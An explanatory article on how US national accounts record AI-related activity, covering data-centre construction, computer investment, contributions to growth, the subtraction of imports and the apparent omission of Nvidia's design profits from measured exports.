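# Measuring AI's contribution to GDP

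## How GDP counts spending, production and imports

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced within a country in a period, counted once. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Department of Commerce, compiles it every quarter. Artificial intelligence enters the total when companies build data centres and fill them with computers, when developers pay for research, and when cloud and AI companies sell services, some of them to households and governments. BEA publishes no combined figure for these activities, so anyone estimating how much of American growth comes from AI has to work from accounts designed for other purposes.

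Spending on AI is clearly large. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), puts the capital expenditure of the large technology companies at more than $275 billion for the first three quarters of 2025. A year later, investment in information processing equipment was growing at an annual rate of 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Yet estimates of AI's contribution to US growth range from about nothing to nearly all of it. Much of that gap comes from two accounting rules, one for imports and one for growth, and both follow from how statisticians calculate GDP.

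### Three measures of one total

Statisticians can reach GDP from three directions. The spending measure adds up final spending, meaning purchases that buyers do not use up in making something else for sale:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The production measure of GDP adds up the value added of all producers. A producer's value added is its output minus its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it used up in production. The income measure adds up the income generated by production: wages and other compensation, taxes on production and imports less subsidies, and gross operating surplus. Gross operating surplus is the value added left after subtracting the first two, before deducting depreciation.

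The production, income and spending measures of GDP agree because they describe the same transactions. Part of a company's sales revenue goes to suppliers, part to employees and part to the government in production taxes, and whatever is left is by definition its surplus. The company's output minus its intermediate inputs must therefore equal the incomes it generates. When all companies are added together, a sale from one to another appears once as a receipt and once as a cost, so the two cancel and only sales to final buyers remain.

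In practice, the spending and income estimates of GDP differ a little because BEA takes the data from different sources. BEA calls the gap the statistical discrepancy. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth that quarter at 4.3% measured by spending and 4.4% measured by income.

According to BEA (2025), only the spending measure of GDP is ready for the "advance" estimate, about 30 days after a quarter ends. The income measure usually arrives with the second estimate and the breakdown by industry with the third. The first claims about AI and growth in any quarter therefore rest on spending data alone, and those data can be revised. BEA's advance estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, which it raised to 4.3% four weeks later. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision partly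 to business investment in the AI buildout and in software.

### Final and intermediate purchases

To avoid counting anything twice, GDP leaves out whatever is already included in the price of something else. In BEA's example, the price of a finished car includes its tyres, so adding the tyre factory's sales to the car factory's would count the tyres twice. In 2012 the total output of all US industries, which includes this kind of double counting, was $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion.

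Whether a purchase is final depends on who buys the product and how long it lasts. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, which is final spending. If a car maker buys the same subscription for its staff, it is an intermediate input, and its cost is included in the price of the cars. Companies also use servers to produce things for sale, but BEA treats anything used in production for more than a year as a fixed asset and counts its purchase as investment, which is also final spending.

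What GDP counts as investment has changed over time. BEA began to capitalise software in 1999, recording spending on it as investment instead of as a current cost, and did the same for research and development in 2013. Without these changes, much of what AI companies spend would not count as investment.

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a paper by BEA economists, applies the rules to AI in three small examples. The examples leave out taxes and price changes.

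In the first, a telecommunications company pays a software designer $100 for a custom customer-service application with AI in it. The designer uses up $20 of rent, electricity, repairs and the like. Its value added is $80, its suppliers' is $20, and the sum is $100. On the spending side there is one entry, $100 of investment in software. On the income side there are $60 of pay and $40 of gross operating surplus. (The paper's text puts the designer's own output at $120. That is the total for the designer and its suppliers together; the accompanying table has the correct $100.)

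In the second case, the telecommunications company makes the same kind of application itself, with the staff and equipment it already has. There is no sale, but BEA still records an asset, made up of $50 of research and $50 of software. Work that a firm does for its own use is called own-account production, and BEA values it at the market price of similar products or at what it cost to make. The company's recorded output rises by $100 and its costs do not change, so its gross operating surplus also rises by $100. GDP is the same as if the company had bought the application.

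In the third example, a designer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and uses it to write software that sells for $100. The fee is an intermediate input. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is the AI provider's value added and $75 the designer's.

| Example | Final spending | Value added | Income | Output of all industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application bought for $100 | $100 software investment | $80 designer, $20 suppliers | $60 pay, $40 surplus | $120 |
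| Application made in-house | $50 research and $50 software investment | $100 telecommunications company | $100 surplus | $100 |
| $25 code generator used to make software | $100 software investment | $25 AI provider, $75 designer | $75 pay, $25 surplus | $125 |

Highfill and colleagues warn against treating $25 as AI's part in the last row. If the code generator made the designer more productive, the gain should be somewhere in the designer's $20 of surplus, and the accounts don't separate it from the rest.

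### Why imports carry a minus sign

Suppose the code generator in the third example belongs to a foreign company. Buyers still spend $100 on the software, but $25 of that pays for work done abroad. GDP is $100 of investment minus $25 of imports, or $75, which equals the designer's value added.

BEA subtracts imports only to remove the foreign goods and services already counted in consumption, investment, government spending and exports. The source data usually do not separate these from domestic products. Retail sales figures, for instance, cover everything a shop sells, wherever it was made. BEA therefore adds up all the spending first and takes out the foreign part at the end.

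The GDP formula subtracts imports because they are already counted in spending, so the subtraction does not lower GDP, though people often read it that way. St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) gives the example of someone who buys an imported car for $30,000. Consumption and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP does not change, which is correct because the car was built abroad. If an American dealer earned a margin on the sale, that margin remains in GDP. Similarly, if a cloud company pays $100 for a server, with $90 going to a foreign manufacturer and $10 to an American distributor, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $90 and GDP rises by $10.

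The misreading is common, and AI has given it new material. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), in a Russian business daily, carried a calculation that imports of AI equipment had "taken" about 1.5 percentage points from US growth in the third quarter, and concluded that AI investment was so far holding the economy back. The 1.5 points are only one side of the entry. The same equipment had gone into investment with a plus sign. Noahpinion's *Why do econ journalists keep making this basic mistake?* collected similar reports from American newspapers and broadcasters about early 2025, when companies were stocking up ahead of tariffs and the first estimate showed the economy shrinking by 0.3%. (BEA has since revised that quarter to growth of 0.1%.)

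An imported server may replace one that an American factory would have made. GDP is then lower because the factory produced less, not because imports are subtracted in the calculation.

Growth is hard to attribute because the spending figures include both foreign and domestic goods. BEA gives the example of a quarter in which inventories of unsold goods contribute most to growth, even though all the added goods were imported. AI investment has the same problem, so economists quote both a gross contribution, before subtracting AI-related imports, and a net contribution, after subtracting them. James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) describes a big contribution from AI investment but a more modest net one, because much of the equipment came from abroad.

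### Contributions to growth

A contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that statisticians assign to one component. A good approximation is:

contribution ≈ share of GDP × growth rate

BEA illustrates contributions to growth with figures from late 2003, when GDP grew by 3.6% and consumer spending contributed 2.2 points. Subtracting those 2.2 points leaves 1.4%, which is how much GDP would have grown if consumer spending had stayed flat and everything else had been the same.

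The official figures use a more exact formula, which BEA's *Estimating Methods* sets out. Write p and q for a component's price and quantity in the earlier period, p′ and q′ for the later one, and P for the change in the overall price index. The contribution of component i is then:

100 × (p′ᵢ/P + pᵢ) × (q′ᵢ − qᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (p′ⱼ/P + pⱼ) × qⱼ

The sum in the denominator runs over all components j. The formula weights each change in quantity by prices from both periods, so the contributions add up to total growth. If prices do not change, it reduces to pᵢ(q′ᵢ − qᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ, which is the component's share of GDP times its growth rate.

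Carpinelli and colleagues use investment in information processing equipment and software as a stand-in for AI, although it also includes ordinary office computers and software of every kind. In the first quarter of 2025, this investment was about 4% of GDP and grew at an annual rate of 36.1%, so its gross contribution to GDP growth was about 0.04 × 36.1, or 1.4 percentage points. The same calculation gives 0.8 points for the second quarter, when the investment grew at a 19.7% rate, and 0.2 points for the third, when it grew at 5.4%.

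Companies were spending more on this equipment and software in the third quarter than in the first, yet the contribution was a seventh of the size. This is because the formula's numerator contains the change in quantity, q′ − q. For example, suppose GDP is $1,000 in the first year, with $40 of AI investment, and everything except AI investment stays fixed.

| Year | AI investment | GDP | Contribution to growth |
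|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $1,000 | – |
| 2 | $50 | $1,010 | 1.0 point |
| 3 | $50 | $1,010 | 0 |
| 4 | $45 | $1,005 | −0.5 point |

In the third year AI investment stays at its peak but adds nothing to growth, because it has stopped rising. In the fourth it falls, which reduces growth even though investment is still above where it began. To keep adding a full percentage point to growth each year, AI investment would have to rise by about 1% of GDP every year.

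The growth rates in these calculations are annual rates, which show what a quarter's pace would amount to over a full year. BEA compounds them, so it reports 5% growth in one quarter, such as from $100 to $105, as 21.6%. The 36.1% above corresponds to about 8% within the quarter. Menzie Chinn's chart for the third quarter of 2026, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), shows investment in computers and software and imports of computers and chips making roughly equal and opposite contributions. The chart uses quarterly rates that aren't annualized, so the contributions are about a quarter of the size they would be in a BEA table.

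### Why there is no AI line

To report AI as a separate line in GDP, BEA would need product categories that contain only AI. Its most detailed tables distinguish three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking, but *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, April 2026) reports no category devoted to AI. BEA staff also do not think of AI as a type of asset; it runs through research, chips and software, which are assets. Company accounts offer little help because the largest AI firms have many other lines of business and seldom report AI separately. BEA could gather the pieces in a satellite account, a supplementary account on a single theme, but it has not yet produced one for AI.

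For now, the general GDP rules determine where each part of AI activity is counted. Each line below also includes much that is unrelated to AI.

| Channel | Place in the accounts |
|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings | Investment: structures |
| Servers, accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models) and networking gear | Investment: equipment |
| Imported chips and servers | Included in investment, then subtracted as imports |
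| Model development and chip design | Investment: research and development |
| AI software, bought or made in-house | Investment: software |
| Cloud and AI services sold to US businesses for current use | Intermediate input; part of the provider's value added, with no separate entry in final spending |
| Cloud and AI services sold to foreign customers from US data centres | Exports of computer services |
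| Household subscriptions | Consumption: services |
| Government purchases of AI services | Government spending |

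## Data-centre buildings and computing equipment as investment

A company that builds a data centre in the United States buys land, puts up a building and installs power systems, cooling systems and servers. Almost all of this spending counts as investment in GDP, but BEA splits it across several categories and records some of it long before the rest.

### One rack in the accounts

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a cost of about $4.5 million per rack for a data centre built around Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a server rack that holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors and takes up less than a square metre of floor. They averaged figures from property consultants and trade publications, adjusting some for the extra cooling such racks need. The last column below shows where each item goes.

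| Item | Cost per rack | Place in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Server rack | $3.00 million | Equipment: computers and peripheral equipment |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million | Mostly structures: data centres |
| Liquid cooling and ventilation | $0.38 million | Mostly structures: data centres |
| Building | $0.24 million | Structures: data centres |
| Other | $0.24 million | Depends on the item |
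| Land | $0.12 million | None |

Land adds nothing to GDP because nobody produced it. The company pays the previous owner $120,000, and the country has as much land as before. Levelling the site is production, so it counts, as does the estate agent's fee. About $4.4 million of the company's $4.5 million in spending counts as investment, and BEA then subtracts any imports when it calculates GDP.

Power and cooling systems are mostly counted as part of the building because of how the Census Bureau defines construction. Its measure, the "value of construction put in place", covers materials installed at the site, labour, architectural and engineering work, overheads, the contractor's profit, and interest and taxes paid during the work, but not land. BEA takes its figures for structures from this measure. Some items, such as a generator that the owner buys separately, may be counted as equipment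 instead.

If everything except the rack and the land counts as structures, the split is about 32% structures and 68% equipment. Using a different approach, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) settled on a similar split of 30% and 70% in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper. They used official 2024 figures on data-centre construction and on equipment spending by information and data-processing companies.

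The $4.5 million does not include a power station, because Carpinelli and colleagues assume that the data centre buys its electricity. If the owner builds a gas plant next door, the plant is recorded under power structures and its turbines under industrial equipment, and neither line is labelled as data-centre investment.

### When the spending counts

Census asks the managers of a sample of construction projects how much work their builders did each month, so GDP includes work on unfinished buildings. For projects worth more than $100 million that take over three years, Census estimates that builders typically do about half the work by value in the first year and 90% by the end of the second. Equipment is recorded as equipment investment when it is bought. Before then, a half-built server counts as a change in inventories if it is in an American factory and is not counted if it is in a foreign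 one.

A data centre with 1,000 of these racks would cost $1.39 billion to construct, or $0.23 billion a quarter if the work were spread evenly over six quarters. BEA publishes quarterly spending at annual rates, four times the amount actually spent. If all the racks arrived in the sixth quarter, recorded investment in the site would therefore be $0.9 billion in each of the first five quarters and $12.9 billion in the sixth. It would be zero in the seventh, and the company's total investment would fall unless it was equipping another site by then. In practice, operators fill their buildings in stages, which smooths the jump, but equipment purchases still lag behind construction.

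In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) treat data-centre construction as a leading indicator of demand for computing. They also point out that the indicator is limited because most of the money goes into the machines rather than the buildings.

### The official series

Four official series cover parts of a data centre, and every one of them covers other things too.

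| Series | AI-related part | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction (Census, BEA) | Buildings, with installed power and cooling | Data centres for web hosting, storage and company records |
| Computers and peripheral equipment (BEA) | AI servers | Ordinary servers, office computers, laptops, printers |
| Communication equipment (BEA) | Switches that connect racks | Telephone networks, office networks |
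| Power facilities (Census, BEA) | Plants and lines built for data centres | Plants and lines for all other customers |

The Census Bureau published no separate figure for data centres until July 2024. Before then, they were counted within private office construction, according to *Diving deeper into construction spending* by NAIOP, a commercial property industry association. They are still part of that category. In October 2026 companies were spending on data-centre construction at an annual rate of $105.2 billion, 93.9% more than a year earlier, according to Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*. That was more than two-thirds of all private office construction, up from 11% before the pandemic. The office total is therefore a misleading measure of demand for offices, since spending on ordinary offices fell in October, to $45.9 billion.

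In September 2025, BEA announced that it would show data centres as a separate category in its detailed tables of investment in structures (BEA, 2025). The series begins in 2020.

Recent construction figures change a good deal after publication. BDCnetwork's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* reported that data-centre spending overtook office spending in December 2025, at about $3.5 billion for the month, or $42 billion a year. In the data that Peck uses, this happened in April 2025, and data-centre spending had reached an annual rate of about $54 billion by that October. Revisions probably explain the difference. Each year, when it publishes its May figures, the Census Bureau recalculates the seasonal adjustment for the previous 88 months and adds late reports from builders.

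Computers and peripheral equipment is by far the largest of the investment categories that AI has visibly changed. It rose from an annual rate of $155.2 billion at the end of 2022 to $406.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Private fixed investment*, a table on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The series may still miss some AI servers. Brandsaas and colleagues note that it leaves out equipment that companies assemble themselves from purchased parts. Large cloud companies design their own servers, and if one buys chips and boards separately, statisticians may count the parts as intermediate inputs rather than investment. Carpinelli and colleagues list the same kind of misclassification among the reasons official figures might understate AI investment.

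The series for communication equipment is harder to use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, does not use it because spending on telecom and office networks obscures spending on data centres. Instead, it builds its own estimate from market research. It estimates the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches at about $36 billion a year, based on the sales of Arista, a maker of network switches, and Arista's share of that market, which was 19% in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assigns 70% of the market to the United States, roughly in line with where the largest cloud companies invest, and adds Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which compete with Ethernet switches. It does not need to estimate networking equipment built into the racks, because the computer series already includes it.

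### Separating AI from ordinary computing

Economists can estimate AI investment from these series in two ways. They can count whole categories and accept that some of the spending is unrelated to AI, or they can estimate what companies would have spent without AI and count only the excess.

Carpinelli and colleagues use all information processing equipment and software as a proxy for AI. Soto and colleagues add up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and say that this involves strong assumptions about what to include. Such totals overstate AI investment. In the fourth quarter of 2025, investment in information processing equipment other than computers ran at an annual rate of $359.4 billion, according to FRED, which was more than investment in computers. This other equipment includes telephone networks, medical scanners and measuring instruments.

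The totals are less misleading about growth, because a category that stays the same size adds nothing to it. The $359.4 billion was slightly less than that year's first-quarter figure of $362.3 billion, so computers accounted for the whole increase in information processing equipment over those three quarters.

Brandsaas and colleagues fit a trend to spending on computers and peripheral equipment from 2015 to 2022, extend it forward, and count spending above it as data-centre equipment. They then add data-centre construction. They leave out software because its recent growth probably reflects AI developments other than running data centres. Epoch AI uses the same years but fits the trend to the category's share of GDP, so its baseline rises faster when GDP does. Because nominal GDP grew quickly in the inflation after 2021, Epoch AI's baseline is higher than a straight line in dollars would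 be, and its estimate of AI spending is lower.

The table uses quarterly figures from FRED to show how much this matters. It applies seven baselines to the same spending, $406.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. All amounts are in billions of dollars at annual rates.

| Baseline | Baseline, Q2 2026 | Excess, Q2 2026 | Rise in the excess over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at the 2022 average | 160 | 246 | 153 |
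| Straight line through 2015–2021 | 175 | 232 | 145 |
| Straight line through 2015–2023 | 178 | 228 | 145 |
| Straight line through 2015–2022 | 185 | 222 | 144 |
| Constant growth rate, 2015–2022 | 198 | 208 | 140 |
| Straight line through 2020–2022 | 224 | 182 | 136 |
| Constant growth rate, 2020–2022 | 253 | 153 | 125 |

Brandsaas and colleagues say that ending their trend in 2021 or 2023 instead makes little difference, and their table supports this. The first year matters more, because companies bought unusually many computers during the pandemic and a baseline that starts in 2020 assumes they would have kept increasing their purchases at that pace. The shape of the trend also matters. Depending on these choices, the estimate of investment in AI equipment ranges from $153 billion to $246 billion, with the highest figure about 60% above the lowest.

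The figures in the last column vary much less. Spending on computers rose by $153 billion over the year, and subtracting the baselines removes between nothing and $28 billion of that. The choice of trend therefore affects estimates of growth less than estimates of size, at least while the boom is this strong. If spending levelled off, the baseline would keep rising and the excess would start to shrink, whatever AI companies were doing.

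Comparing spending with a trend also cannot separate AI purchases from ordinary ones. In the third quarter of 2023, spending on computers was about $16 billion below the straight line through 2015–2022, so the method gives a negative figure for AI investment, even though data centres were already filling with GPUs. Companies had cut back on ordinary computers after the pandemic, which hid the AI purchases. Epoch AI says the method could now overstate AI investment, because some of the excess may be ordinary equipment, or understate it, because companies may be spending less on ordinary equipment than the trend implies. Soto and colleagues add that such estimates may become less reliable over time, as other trends change what companies would have bought without AI.

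Some outside evidence suggests that the excess is mostly AI. Epoch AI finds that growth in the computer series since mid-2023 closely follows net imports of GPUs and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

Brandsaas and colleagues checked the above-trend measure against individual data-centre plans recorded by Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks building projects. Its records usually give the cost of the whole project, including equipment. In the past, companies had abandoned about a third of such plans, and the rest took an average of 11 months to start construction. A $1 billion project then took about 19 months to build. Brandsaas and colleagues spread each project's cost evenly over its construction period and added up the projects, which gave totals close to the above-trend measure. Census draws its own construction sample from Dodge, so the check and the measure are not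 fully independent for buildings, but the computer series is a separate source.

They also used the same simulation to forecast. From the plans on file in September 2025, they expected data-centre investment to rise from about $180 billion a year at the end of 2025 to $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026, with a range from $240 billion to $450 billion. The excess over their trend was about $222 billion in that quarter, and data-centre construction was at most about $75 billion, judging by how fast it has grown since. Together these come to just under $300 billion at most, which is well below the central forecast but inside the range. The forecast depended heavily on a few very large projects, and it is too early to know whether companies have dropped them or only delayed them.

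### Company capital spending

The capital spending that big technology companies report can't be counted directly in US GDP, though journalists often quote it because the figures are large and come out every quarter. Carpinelli and colleagues put the 2024 total at $245 billion for eight companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta, Tesla, CoreWeave and IBM.

Much of the spending is outside the United States. Microsoft planned to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its 2025 financial year and said that more than half would be in the United States. The rest, possibly more than $30 billion, would count towards other countries' GDP as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that the United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's figure for the largest cloud companies is higher, at 70%, and the companies publish too little to determine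 the US share.

Company figures also include land and spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and Tesla's car factories. Some companies' financial years don't match the calendar year, and a payment may fall in a different quarter from the construction or delivery it pays for.

Leasing causes the opposite error. If a developer builds a $1 billion data centre and rents it to a cloud company, US investment rises by $1 billion during construction, but the cloud company's purchases of property and equipment don't change. The rent is an intermediate input to its cloud services. Soto and colleagues warn that cloud companies are leasing more of their capacity, so their reported spending could fall further behind total investment in AI infrastructure.

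In the first nine months of 2025, the eight companies reported more than $275 billion of capital spending, while all American businesses together bought about $189 billion of computers and peripheral equipment. Only about $57 billion of those purchases was above the trend that Brandsaas and colleagues use, and data-centre construction added roughly $30 billion. Data-centre investment above trend in the official data was therefore less than a third of the companies' reported spending. Part of the difference is ordinary spending that the trend removes, and part arises because the official data do not fully cover equipment that companies assemble themselves, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

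### Growth and size in 2025 and 2026

Real investment in computers and peripheral equipment grew at annualized rates of 103.7%, 61.7% and 46.1% in the first three quarters of 2025 (Carpinelli and colleagues) and 80.0% in the fourth (FRED, *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*). These rates are adjusted for prices and for quality improvements, which matter a great deal for computers. Without these adjustments, spending rose by about half, from $178.7 billion in 2024 to $270.8 billion in 2025 (FRED).

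Private fixed investment grew at rates of 7.1%, 4.4% and 1.0% in the first three quarters. Information processing equipment and software contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points of that growth, so the rest, taken together, shrank slightly in each quarter. Investment in structures fell even though data-centre construction was booming, because data centres were still a small part of the total.

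Spending on computers kept rising in 2026 and in the second quarter was 60% higher than a year before. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, cites BEA's advance estimate of 37.4% real growth in computers and related equipment for the third quarter. Wiseman gave the same number for information processing equipment, a wider category, so the growth rate for computers alone is uncertain.

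BEA then raised its estimate of investment along with GDP. According to 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, growth in business investment in equipment was revised up from 20.9% to 21.8%, and growth in all business investment was 16.1%, where Rainey had reported 12.7%. The equipment figure hardly changed, so the revision has little to do with servers. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that much of the change in investment was in software, and that BEA attributed it mainly to revised price data. Companies had not necessarily spent more on software than BEA first thought, because the same spending counts as more software when prices are revised down.

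Total construction spending in September 2026 was 2.7% lower than a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau, but data-centre construction had nearly doubled by October. Data centres now make up about an eighth of private nonresidential construction.

US GDP is roughly $32 trillion a year, so spending on computers and peripheral equipment was about 1.3% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026. It was 0.6% in 2022 and about 1% in late 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, after which spending on computers fell by a quarter in a year. Data-centre construction, at its October rate, is another 0.3%. Data-centre buildings and the equipment spending above its 2015–2022 trend together came to about 0.9% of GDP in the second quarter, before subtracting imports.

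## Imported chips and servers

Most of the computers in American data centres come from abroad, so AI investment adds much less to US GDP than the amount spent. But a large part of the price of those computers is profit for Nvidia, an American company, and the spending measure of GDP appears to leave out most of that profit.

### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design accelerators in the United States but own no plants to make them. The chip industry calls such companies "fabless", and statisticians call them "factoryless goods producers". TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, though Carpinelli and colleagues note that some American plants have begun production with public subsidies. Each accelerator also needs memory. According to Soto and colleagues, two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of working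 memory, and an even larger share of the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to the processor.

Contractors in Asia then put the processor and memory into one package. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro build the packages into servers and racks in Asia, the United States and, increasingly, Mexico.

Ownership follows a different path from the goods. Nvidia pays contractors to make its chips and usually sells them to a server maker while they are still abroad. The server maker then sells the finished machines to an American data-centre owner. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives the example of a chip that costs Nvidia $10,000 to have made, is sold to the server maker for $40,000 and is sold to the data-centre owner for $50,000 as part of a server. Nvidia's gross margin in this example is 75%, which matches the 75.0% it reported for the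 three months to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

The table applies the same proportions to the $3 million rack from the data-centre example. The split between Taiwan and Korea is only illustrative, and for simplicity all the remaining work takes place in Mexico.

| Stage | Country | Value added | Recorded in that country's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and packaging the processors | Taiwan | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
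| Memory | Korea | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Design | United States | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Server parts and assembly | Mexico | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

Taiwan records exports of $0.4 million and Korea $0.2 million. Mexico imports chips for $2.4 million and exports a rack for $3 million, so its GDP rises by $0.6 million. In the United States, the data-centre owner's purchase adds $3 million to investment and $3 million to imports, which leaves GDP unchanged in that quarter.

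The rest of the data centre, excluding land, costs about $1.39 million per rack, and American workers do the building on site. If all the materials were American too, the whole $1.39 million would count towards GDP, but often some are imported. If $0.3 million of the transformers and chillers came from abroad, BEA would subtract that as well, and this part of the data centre would add $1.09 million per rack.

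### The designer's profit

The $3 million import price includes $1.8 million that Nvidia earned by designing the chips in the United States. Subtracting the whole price therefore removes American as well as foreign value. That would be correct if US exports also included the $1.8 million, because the export would offset that part of the import and GDP would rise by $1.8 million. Whether exports include it depends on how the companies arrange the sale.

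| Arrangement | US exports | US imports | Effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells the chips abroad; BEA records goods at the border | $0 | $3.0 million | $0 |
| Nvidia sells the chips abroad; BEA records changes of ownership | $2.4 million of goods | $3.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Nvidia brings the chips into the United States at cost, then exports them to Mexico | $2.4 million of goods | $3.6 million | $1.8 million |
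| The manufacturer pays Nvidia a royalty and sells the chips itself | $1.8 million of intellectual property | $3.0 million | $1.8 million |
| An Irish affiliate owns the design and keeps the profit | $0 | $3.0 million | $0 |

Investment is $3 million in every row, and the same people do the same work. Where imports are $3.6 million, they consist of the $3 million rack and the $0.6 million that Nvidia pays to have the chips made.

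Other companies' design profits usually do count toward US GDP. When Apple sells an iPhone in the United States, it adds its markup after the phone crosses the border, so imports include only what it paid the manufacturer. Epoch AI explains that when Apple sells one abroad, a foreign affiliate typically makes the sale and pays Apple in the United States for its intellectual property, and that payment counts as a US export.

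That payment can be too small. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, described how Apple charged its offshore subsidiary a relatively low price for the rights to its technology. Much of the profit then stayed with the subsidiary. The profit still belonged to American shareholders, but BEA recorded it as investment income from abroad, which counts towards gross national income but not GDP. In the Irish example, the $1.8 million would count towards Ireland's GDP.

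Nvidia's case is different because it books most of its profit in the United States. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's US pre-tax profit at about $120 billion between January 2025 and January 2026. The *Income Taxes* note in Nvidia's annual report gives a tax charge of $21.4 billion, or 15.1% of pre-tax profit, which implies pre-tax profit of about $141 billion worldwide. About 85% of the profit is therefore booked in the United States and should be in US GDP.

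Epoch AI looked for it in each category of exports where it might be:

- Goods exports come from customs records, and the chips do not leave the United States when Nvidia sells them.
- Exports of intellectual property require a foreign buyer or licensee. TSMC doesn't pay Nvidia for designs; Nvidia pays TSMC for manufacturing. These exports did rise by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, but about 65% of the rise came from low-tax countries such as Ireland, Switzerland and Luxembourg, while most of Nvidia's contractors are in Taiwan.
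- Service exports do not fit because Nvidia sells finished chips. Exports of computer-related services also show no jump around 2024, when its profits took off.
- "Merchanting" covers goods that a company buys and resells abroad without changing them. Nvidia buys bare pieces of silicon and sells packaged chips, so its goods do not qualify. BEA records less than $1 billion of merchanting a year.

Carpinelli and colleagues had already suggested that official statistics might miss such profits. Economists more often attribute the small net effect of AI investment to imports alone, but Epoch AI argues that much of the value they count as foreign is American.

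BEA counts Nvidia's spending on chip design in GDP as research investment. Epoch AI compares this to a furniture factory whose construction counts towards GDP but whose furniture does not.

### What the international rules require

The relevant rules are in the International Monetary Fund's *Balance of Payments Manual*, which matches the SNA, the international rulebook for national accounts. Until about 2008, the rules called for recording trade in goods when the goods crossed a border. The manual's sixth edition calls for recording it when the goods change owners. Under that rule, Nvidia's purchase from TSMC would be an import and its sale to a Mexican server maker would be an export, although neither shipment enters the United States.

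BEA's *Factoryless Goods Producers* (2014) explained why the United States would not follow. American customs forms record goods that cross the border, not what an American company pays for materials abroad or charges a foreign buyer there. BEA had no survey that collected this information and therefore had no plans to change its main accounts. According to Epoch AI, BEA's methods manual still excluded such sales from exports in June 2026.

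A related American proposal to classify factoryless companies as manufacturers also met political opposition. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that products of foreign factories would be counted as "U.S. exports" and that designers and brand managers at companies like Apple would be counted as manufacturing workers. It argued that this would distort the figures for trade, jobs and GDP.

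The seventh edition of the IMF's balance of payments manual, published in 2025, is clearer still. Epoch AI reads it as requiring countries to count sales like Nvidia's as goods exports even if the company resells the goods unaltered. BEA took five years to implement the previous revision of the SNA. Epoch AI also suggests recording the profit as an export of intellectual property to the country where the chips are made. This would avoid counting foreign manufacturing as American, but it would break the international rules.

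BEA and Epoch AI disagree about what a change would do. In the companion *Factoryless Goods Producers* (2014) note on conceptual impacts, BEA argued that total GDP would stay the same because American economic activity would not have changed. Exports and imports might change, but changes in consumption and investment would offset this.

That argument doesn't work for the rack. The data-centre owner invests $3 million under either rule, so nothing offsets the additional $1.8 million of net exports. And if Nvidia sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a data centre in France, there is no American consumption or investment to adjust. Both rules measure the same activity, but the current one misses part of it. Epoch AI reports that BEA confirmed its analysis, but the reply it quotes explains which data are missing and does not mention the effect on GDP.

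The income measure of GDP includes Nvidia's wages and profits, so it should grow faster than the spending measure as Nvidia's profits rise. According to BEA, it grew 0.1 percentage points faster in both the second and third quarters of 2026. But this is weak evidence, because other errors in the two measures are larger. In the first quarter of 2026, the income measure was 0.9% lower than the spending measure, even though it includes profits that the spending measure omits.

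### How much is missing

Epoch AI estimates that omitting these exports has lowered measured US growth over the past year by about 0.3 percentage points. It uses Nvidia's American operating profit as a proxy for them.

Nvidia's latest results give a slightly higher figure. Its operating income was $63.7 billion in the three months to July 2026, up from $28.4 billion a year earlier, an increase of about $141 billion at an annual rate. If 85% of that increase belongs in the United States, the missing amount rose by about $120 billion, or nearly 0.4% of GDP.

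Both figures could be too high. If Nvidia brings some chips into the United States at cost and adds its profit there, GDP already includes that profit. The figures could also be too low, because operating profit excludes American expenses for coordinating production, which are also part of the missing value. Neither calculation adjusts for changes in chip prices.

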